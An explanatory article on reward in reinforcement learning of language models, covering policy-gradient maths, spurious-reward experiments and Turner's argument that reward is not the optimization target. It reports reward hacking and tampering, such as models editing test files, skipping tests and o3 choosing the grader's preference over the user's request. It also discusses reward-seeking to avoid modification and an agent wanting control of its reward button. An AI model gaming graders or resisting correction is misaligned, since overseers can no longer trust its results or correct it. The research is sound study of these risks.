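# Reward as a training signal and as a goal in question-answering models

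## What reward does in training and what it would mean to want it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. A scoring procedure gives each piece of behavior a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely heavily on reinforcement learning, especially for work that a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming.

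AI safety researchers disagree about whether training a model on a reward makes it want that reward. An old fear is that a system trained to answer accurately would start to pursue accuracy as a goal and seek resources to get more of it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on a score does not by itself make a model want the score. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published measurements in which some models adjusted their behavior to what they believed the scoring procedure favored. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two camps define their terms differently.

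### From predicting text to answering for a score

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, from the tokens so far. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the billions of numerical weights inside the network until it predicts an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, as well as it can. This gives the model a lot of knowledge but doesn't train it to answer a question and stop. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained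 further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, usually begins with imitation of good question-and-answer pairs and then moves to reinforcement learning. Until recently, reinforcement learning was a small part of training. By Lambert's figures, it took 147,000 hours of chip time for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, or about 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used for pretraining the underlying model. The share at the leading companies has been rising since.

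Suppose a model must answer the exam question "What is 17 times 24?" It writes some working and then a final answer. A short program compares that answer with the key, 408, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) uses this rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also requires the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program can find it, and adds a second reward of equal weight for keeping to the format. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

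The reward is the 1 or 0, and it matters only because the training process uses it to compute the change to the weights. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. In this example, the grader is an answer key and a few lines of code. Elsewhere it may be a set of tests that a computer program must pass, a person, or a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human judgments. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Before training, the policy might give 408 a probability of 0.3 and 398 a probability of 0.2, and spread the rest over other numbers. Policy-gradient algorithms then sample answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

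An episode is the stretch of actions that share one reward. For the exam question, it is one question and one answer, so training makes hundreds of tokens of working more or less likely together, based on a single number. An episode doesn't have to match a conversation. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, describes a model that earns a separate reward for checking its own work. The checking is then its own episode, even in the same transcript. Several transcripts can also share one reward.

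Training usually uses the reward to update the model's weights, and the reward does not appear in the text the model reads. After answering the same question a thousand times in training, the model has different weights, but it may have no record of its scores.

### Three claims about maximizing reward

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the aim of this kind of training as

$$\underset{\theta}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \ \mathbb{E}\,[R(y, y^*)]$$

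where θ stands for the weights, y for an answer sampled from the model, y* for the reference answer, R for the reward and 𝔼 for the average over questions and sampled answers. It is easy to read this as a description of what the model is after. But the quantity that varies in the maximization is θ. Engineers and their algorithm are searching for good weights, and the formula is silent on what a network with those weights would be trying to do, if anything. "The model maximizes reward" can therefore mean at least three things.

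One claim about reward is that training selects for it. Almost nobody disputes this selection claim, since after enough training a model is more likely to give the rewarded answer, 408, than it was before. But selecting for reward also favors everything that reliably accompanies it. A model might answer 408 because it multiplies well, because it cares about being right, or because it has worked out what the grader wants, and it would earn the same reward of 1 in each case. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris group the motives that could lead to high reward. A model could pursue reward or something very close to it, want something else in the long run and need high reward to keep its influence, or have a patchwork of narrower drives and habits that produce the same outputs. The selection claim gives no way to tell which of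 these motives a model has.

A stronger reading, the as-if claim, is that the model behaves as if it wanted reward. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" in this sense, as a description of inputs and outputs that helps to predict decisions, without claiming that the network contains anything like a motive. The as-if claim has content only where wanting reward and doing the task would lead to different answers. Suppose the answer key contains a misprint, 418, and the model has seen the key. A model that behaves as if it wanted reward writes 418. This one case is weak evidence, because a model that habitually copies any key in view would give the same output. To support the as-if claim, an experimenter would have to vary the situation, using cases such as a misprinted key, a lenient human marker, and a test suite with a hole in it.

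The stronger representation claim is that the network contains a representation of the reward or the grader, and that the model chooses actions for the sake of it. Because this claim is about causes inside the model, good behavioral evidence for the as-if claim does not establish it. Redwood Research argues that a model can act as though it wanted return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, without working out how to get it each time, because most of the reasoning can be cached.

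Turner's complaint is about people who start from the selection claim and arrive at the representation claim without an argument for the steps between.

### Reward optimizers and reward-seekers

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner says such an agent need not explicitly represent reward, so the definition requires only that it act as if it wants reward. The misprinted key is a suitable test because writing 418 gets the reward but gives up the task.

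*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a matter of degree: a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it thinks that grader will score well. "Grader" here also covers the scoring of a test after training and a monitor that watches a model in use. The paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, so the same model could show a lot of it on programming tasks that resemble its training and little in ordinary chat. The definition adopts only part of the representation claim, because it requires the model to represent its grader but not to value the grader's approval for its own sake.

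The main experiments in the paper concern style choices with no right answer, such as whether a program builds a list in one compact line or in an explicit loop. The exam question can involve a similar choice. Suppose an answerer, meaning a model trained to answer questions, believes that its grader gives higher marks for showing partial products, while its users would prefer only the final number. It writes 340 + 68 = 408, but would leave out the partial products if that belief changed. On questions like this one, the model is reward-seeking. Now suppose it learns that the answer key lists 418, but still writes 408 every time and gets a zero. This model is not a reward optimizer, because it follows the grader's preferences only on choices the task leaves open and keeps to the task whenever task and reward conflict.

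The reverse mismatch is also possible in principle. A model with no concept of a grader could have habits that reliably led it to the reward and away from the task. It would count as a reward optimizer but fail the 2026 definition, so neither definition contains the other. For language models, though, reward-seeking is the easier condition to meet. They have read about graders and rewards in pretraining, so they can easily form a representation of them, whereas reliably abandoning the task is a demanding requirement. Evidence of reward-seeking in a model is therefore compatible with Turner having been right about reward optimizers, and a lack of reward optimizers is little evidence of how much reward-seeking there is.

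Some observed behavior comes closer to meeting Turner's definition. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It chose reward over the task, which is the sort of choice Turner had in mind. But Turner's definition requires a model to choose this way reliably, and the researchers picked this transcript by hand.

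The meaning of "reward-seeker" has already begun to shift. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempted replication that did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. It describes reward-seekers as models that come to care about whatever produces their reward. The phrase "care about" reintroduces the idea of valuing, which Højmark and colleagues had left out.

### Hacking, tampering and reasons for either

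Reward hacking is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately sets up a clear case. The model has to use a small lookup table to turn six digits into a string of twelve, each a 1 or a 2. The grader compares only the last two digits, which is like accepting 308 as the answer to 17 times 24 because the correct answer, 408, also ends in 08. Of the 4,096 possible strings, one is correct, but 1,023 wrong ones have the same ending and also earn full reward.

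A model can learn to hack its reward with no notion that a grader exists. Højmark and colleagues mention a programming model that has simply learned to attach a "skip this test" marker to difficult tests. In an older example, which they also exclude from reward-seeking, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled and crashed into targets for points and never finished the race. Conversely, a reward-seeker with a careful grader may never hack anything.

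Developers know that some graders are easier to exploit than others. *DeepSeek-R1* kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because the team had seen them fall to reward hacking in large training runs. *Soft-SVeRL* calls exact checkers reliable and says the policy can't directly manipulate them. Exact checkers do resist that kind of manipulation, but they can still check too little, as the two-digit grader does.

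Reward tampering means changing the reward mechanism itself. Opening the file that holds the key and replacing 408 with 7 is tampering, while writing 308 for the lax grader is hacking without tampering. Tampering that raises the reward is a special case of hacking, because it is an unintended way to get a high score, and authors do not always separate the two. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues call these models reward hackers, though the tests were the grader, so editing them was also tampering. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a model would get no reinforcement for raising the reward recorded in a log file if it left the reward that training uses unchanged.

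A model pursues reward terminally if it values reward for its own sake, and instrumentally if reward is a means to something else, such as keeping the trainers from modifying it. Both kinds of model answer 408 while a grader is watching, which is why Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The two behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because the instrumental kind then has no reason to keep pursuing reward. A model might likewise value correct answers for their own sake, or only because they have tended to score well.

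A goal could lead a question-answering model to do more than answer questions. A model with an accuracy goal chooses actions because they make its answers correct. If it has the means, it could therefore have reason to collect more data, take more computing power or prevent an interruption, even though no one graded those actions in training. How far a model with a reward goal would go depends largely on what it considers an episode. Redwood Research argues that a model whose reward arrives after one short task has little chance of overpowering anyone first, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough time. A model that learned only habits of answering may still give wrong or misleading answers, but those habits need not lead it to do anything else. All of these models could have the same training record, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection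 model* warns that near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

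## A three-answer model trained by policy gradient

Policy-gradient training is easiest to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model can give only three answers to "What is 17 times 24?" It gives the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.2, and the wrong answers 398 and 418 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The grader gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. We can train this model with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out the method for small neural networks, and the policy-gradient algorithms now used on language models build on it.

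### The update, step by step

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) for the reward that y earns. The average reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

which is 0.2 for the untrained model. To raise J, a training program needs its gradient, the list of how fast J changes as each weight changes. The rewards don't depend on the weights. Only the probabilities do, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y)$$

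This sum runs over every possible answer. That is easy with three answers and hopeless with a language model, which could write more strings than anyone could list. A rule from calculus gets around the problem: the gradient of log π(y) equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). Substituting it gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The right-hand side is now an average over answers, weighted by how often the model gives each one. A program can estimate an average from samples. It lets the model answer once, looks up the reward for that answer and changes the weights θ by

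$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

where α is the step size. The gradient of log π(y) is the direction in which the sampled answer becomes likelier fastest, and the reward determines how far to go.

In the three-answer model, the weights can be the three logits. These are raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability is 1 minus its probability for its own logit, and the negative of the corresponding answer's probability for each other logit. Suppose the model answers 408 and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). With a step size of 1, the logits change by these amounts, which multiplies the old probabilities by e^0.8, e^−0.5 and e^−0.3, or about 2.23, 0.61 and 0.74. The products are 0.445, 0.303 and 0.222, and dividing them by their sum, 0.971,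 gives new probabilities of about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

One correct sample has more than doubled the chance of getting the question right. If the model had answered 398, the reward would have been 0 and the logits would not have changed. The model samples 408 a fifth of the time, so the average change in the logits is a fifth of (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), or (0.16, −0.10, −0.06). Differentiating J directly gives the same result. Williams proved that, in general, when all parameters share a step size, the average update is the step size times the gradient of the expected reward.

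### Baselines and groups

Plain REINFORCE trains poorly when all the rewards are large. Adding 10 to every reward gives 408 a reward of 11 and the wrong answers a reward of 10. The ranking of the answers is the same, but a single sample of 398 now raises its probability above 0.999. The average update is unchanged because the extra pushes toward each answer cancel over many samples. Still, a model couldn't be trained this way, because the first few samples would determine which answer it learned.

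The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, making the multiplier R(y) − b. This does not change the average update as long as b does not depend on the answer just sampled. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. The average of ∇ log π(y) is therefore 0, and remains 0 when multiplied by a constant. Williams included the baseline in the name REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", in which the offset reinforcement is R − b and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

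A natural baseline for the three-answer model is its average reward, 0.2. These are the probabilities after a single step of size 1:

| What happened | 408 | 398 | 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 408 sampled, reward 1, no baseline | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 408 sampled, reward 1, baseline 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 398 sampled, reward 0, no baseline | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
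| 398 sampled, reward 0, baseline 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

With a baseline, sampling a wrong answer makes that answer less likely. But most of the probability it loses goes to 418, which is also wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, gets its baseline from the model's own attempts. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i receives an advantage, a multiplier that replaces the raw reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define it as

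$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where r_i is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Say the model answers eight times and gets 408 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

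If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group does not change the model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, a single correct answer out of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65.

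Adding 10 to every reward in the group doesn't affect training, because the mean rises by 10 and the spread stays the same. A model that earned 11s throughout training is therefore no better off, in any way its weights could reflect, than one that earned 1s. Similarly, a grader that gave −1 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one would produce the same model as one that gave 1 and 0. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter here either.

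### What the multiplier strengthens

The reward is a number from outside the network. The training program multiplies it by the gradient for an answer the model has already given, so a reward of 1,000 for answering 418 would have no effect until the model gave that answer. Williams describes the learner's random outputs as its way of searching, and if the search never reaches an answer, there is no gradient for that answer's reward to multiply. The probability of an unsampled answer can still change, as 418's did when 398 became less likely, but that change doesn't depend on the reward 418 would have earned.

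Experiments with faulty graders support this. In one set that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted any response containing a trigger. The damage tracked the product of how often the model already produced the trigger and how much the trigger improved its advantage. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't change the model's habits, because using it didn't earn enough reward.

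Real answers are longer than one token. The log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one multiplier applies to all of them. Chen and colleagues state that in GRPO, the advantage of each token is the advantage of the whole response. In one possible case, four of the eight attempts at 17 times 24 open with the sentence "The grader checks only the last number." If one of those four is correct and three are wrong, the pushes on that sentence add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding, because the sentence went with success no more often than average. If both correct answers are among the four, the total is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.31, and the model becomes more likely to open by thinking about its grader, whether or not the sentence helped.

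The same holds for computation that never appears in the text. Backpropagation computes the gradient for each weight, so the update affects whatever inside the network could make the sampled tokens more likely. That might be circuitry for multiplication, or a representation of what graders like, if the network has one and it contributed. Competition between two such routes to the same answer comes up with coding agents.

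Turner's 2022 essay starts from this picture of reward as a multiplier. The derivation gives no reason to think that a model must want reward, but it doesn't rule that out. If wanting reward made good answers more likely, training would strengthen it, as it would anything else with that effect. The three-answer model is also too small to show what happens on other questions. It has a separate logit for each answer to a single question, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every question, so the same update rule may make 408 more likely by improving the model's multiplication in general or by strengthening some narrower habit.

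### Training on coin flips

Researchers can test this derivation with a grader that ignores the answer and sets the reward by coin flip. Every answer then has the same average reward, so the average update is that reward times the average of ∇ log π(y), which is zero. Accuracy should stay flat when averaged over many runs, though it may drift in any single run.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on a real model, and its accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model with about 7 billion weights. They changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1, except that the wrong-answer rule also used only some of the training problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems.

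| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Biased coins with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also led to large gains, at different speeds. A probability of 0 necessarily had no effect, because all rewards within a group are then identical.

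In the experiment with wrong answers, Shao and colleagues picked questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. They suggest two explanations that make the result less surprising. Many of these answers may have been close to the truth, so that the reward still favored mostly sound working, and a response also had to contain a readable final answer to earn any reward. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded every answer except the correct one on newly generated arithmetic, and the model's performance collapsed.

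Shao and colleagues ran the same rewards on eight more models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When rewards were random or went to wrong answers, the Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did not clearly improve with random rewards, though they did under every other rule.

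Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed from the other models at least in part because it often wrote Python code as part of its working. It did this in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9 percent on answers with code and 28.0 percent on the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 percent, and accuracy rose with it. To produce the habit directly, Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4 percent without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Code can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing "python", the wrong-answer rule worked as well as before on MATH-500, although the box rule stopped helping.

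In the coin-flip runs, no answer could make the reward more likely, yet the model became much more accurate. A rise in accuracy under reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired a goal of being accurate or of getting reward. In these runs, training seems to have strengthened ways of working that the model already had.

### Rival explanations

Why the updates didn't cancel is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues favor an explanation based on clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm takes several steps from one batch of samples and compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. Once a token has become more than 1.2 times as likely, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise its probability further but still applies those that would lower it. Below 0.8 times the original probability, it does the reverse. With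 random rewards, probabilities that move outside this range therefore tend to return to it.

The effect of the two limits depends on how probable a token already is. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts with probability 0.85 and has an upper limit of 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever applies, and the net push is upward. A rare token easily reaches its upper limit and gets pulled back. Clipping with coin-flip rewards therefore favors whatever the model was already likely to write, such as Python.

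When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although some unclipped runs still rose by chance. But in Chen and colleagues' runs of the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also found that clipping never took effect on more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their training runs are better evidence than this calculation, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out to zero, while a small steady bias from clipping would not.

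Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two methods based on the true policy gradient, or a close variant of it, kept accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it only with true ones. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested the algorithms without a language model, on a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO came to favor whichever option was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. So GRPO is biased toward options that are already likely, but the difference between seeds is a reason to distrust any single run in which accuracy rises. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping bias as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not necessarily reflect any real improvement in ability.

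A second dispute is about what the familiar behavior was. Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these unfinished problems. On a newer test, its completion rate was zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained on those. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards* also supports their argument with its results on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data. True rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

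*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorization inside the network and identifies layers where, it argues, training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it tries to explain.

Some of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, the standard formatting around a question, made the untrained Qwen model perform much worse. Without the template, the model scored about as high before training as it did after training on spurious rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers in this area. They argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

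However, contamination does not easily explain every result. Chen and colleagues got gains from random rewards on a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs. This rebuts the contamination explanation only partly, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama and its teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. They propose instead that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by accident. *Mirage or Method?* likewise traces such surprising results to models that are already good at the task. Yet in Chen and colleagues' formula, the average loss from random grading equals the total advantage a perfect grader would have given the correct answers. With six of eight answers correct, both are 1.5, so the average push is zero. The formula may therefore help explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but not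 why it rises.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence against contamination as the sole cause. They trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. At a checkpoint early in mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent. Four of the eight runs account for this gain, ending between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

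Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the difference can't come from which answers happened to earn a reward. In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve and no answer to remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real test problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. They think the training may help a model use knowledge it already has, but they allow that the model may only be learning to pick its next tokens in a way that produces correct answers more reliably.

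## The trash-collecting robot: Turner's 2022 argument and its critics

Turner begins the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, a step called credit assignment. The person might have thought that seeing friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby, or that it was time to take out a wallet, but none of these thoughts was about reward. The person becomes more likely to go out for pizza again without becoming more interested in reward.

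Another person might eat the same slice while thinking about how it will activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and over many meals this person would come to care more about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that people and machines can become reward optimizers in this way, but he argues that a machine trained with rewards is unlikely to start out like the second person.

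### The robot and the button

In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. It doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward.
2. Early in training, the robot's successful decisions come from computations about trash, such as a rule to grab any trash in the middle of the camera image.
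3. Training therefore produces a robot that steers toward putting trash away.
4. The robot may later learn that the button triggers the updates. It will judge the plan of pressing the button by the motives it has by then, which are about trash.
5. Pressing the button puts no trash in the can, so the robot has no reason to press it.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something pleasant that anyone would want. A robot that understood the button would know that pressing it makes further presses more likely, and it's hard to see why a robot that cares about trash would want that. It would even have a reason to avoid the button, since a robot that had trained itself to press buttons would no longer put trash away. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might have, and that it explains why people usually don't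 wirehead (stimulate their own reward circuitry directly).

Turner concludes only that the robot wouldn't take the button for the sake of reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

The claim about early training needs the most support. At that stage, the robot might think that putting trash away will lead to reward, and training might then strengthen that thought. Turner responds by asking why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while the reward depends on its actions. But a robot trained with REINFORCE or PPO usually can't see the reward, so it would have to infer that one existed.

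A robot could also press the button by accident. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for putting trash away and 100 for pressing the button, and starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button on each try. With a baseline of 1 and a step size of 0.1, REINFORCE changes nothing as long as the robot puts trash away. Over 10,000 tries, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 1 percent. But a single press would raise the probability of pressing it again to over 99 percent. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

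Turner also uses this dependence on what the robot tries to answer the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning. These theorems show that an algorithm will, under certain conditions, find a policy that earns as much reward as possible. If they applied to people, Turner says, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. They don't apply, because a real agent can't try everything, and an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

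Turner predicts that agents won't "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, but he expects them to have weaker, secondary values around it. He considers people the best remaining evidence that an agent can value reward in itself. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That would be choosing reward over the task if pleasure corresponds to reward in the brain, but Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related.

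### Reward functions and utility functions

Turner also prefers to treat a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, a rule for when to strengthen an agent's recent decisions and by how much. He thinks most practitioners instead read it like a utility function, as a statement of how good each outcome, such as having the trash put away, is relative to the others. His claim about what reward functions are could be true even if every trained robot ended up pressing the button.

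The two readings differ in practice because a utility function ranks even outcomes that never happen, whereas a reward for something the agent never does has no effect on training. Designers also often reward intermediate steps, such as approaching the trash can, a technique called reward shaping. They do this because it helps to produce a robot that puts trash away, not because they think approaching the can is good in itself. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which rewards would build good motives.

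Turner quotes surveys that describe the agent's job as maximizing reward to show that the field is confused. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the quotations are correct, because people use these algorithms to find policies with high reward. Richard Ngo, who has also written on AI alignment, proposed separating the target of the algorithm from the target of the policy it trains, and complained that Turner's title implies there is only one. This distinction doesn't affect Turner's claim about policies, but it makes many of the textbook statements he objects to harmless.

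Turner says the choice of algorithm shouldn't affect his claim about utility, provided the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates, but that it might affect his prediction about motives. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which train a policy without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. Systems that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward are a different case, and Turner never denied that an agent explicitly built to maximize reward would do so. He also warned in the original text that he hadn't analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

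An earlier correction, from November 2022, also bears on the robot argument. Turner had written that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, asked how, in that case, a language model that began with only statistical associations between words could start to consider their meanings. Turner conceded that his wording was wrong for reasons like this, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. So training can create new computations, including, in principle, a representation of reward in a robot that had none. Turner still thinks it is easier to build on concepts a network already has. That is plausible, but it means the first step of the argument holds only as a tendency.

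### Selection and the correlates of reward

Christiano's main objection was that training would favor reward-focused thinking however it arose. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, should therefore select for this kind of thinking over time. In his view, anyone who expects otherwise should be able to explain why training would miss a better policy.

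Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, makes a similar argument in *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. The essay is about models that "play the training game" by doing whatever gets a high score. She writes that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers guess such shortcomings correctly many times before feeling reassured.

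Turner first answers the selection argument with the example of evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. So the fact that training selects for reward doesn't show that the trained agent pursues reward. Christiano considered this weak evidence, because a lot goes on in human brains besides a search for high reward, and because people do have a fairly strong desire for descendants. The example does refute the claim that selecting for something guarantees an agent that wants it. But one case can't show how often selection fails in this way, and evolution has had only a few generations to act on people who know what a gene is.

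His other answer is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. If trash is always in the can when the button is pressed, selection doesn't favor a robot that wants reward over one that wants the trash put away.

Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk objected that much of Turner's argument was old. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. A designer searched for a bottle cap that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself isn't searching for anything. A neural network might run a search of its own, and the paper calls the criterion used in that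 search the mesa-objective, in contrast to the base objective used in training. It also has an example very close to Turner's, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and might afterwards go to a blue door or to a red object that isn't a door. The paper uses evolution as an analogy too, but warns that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

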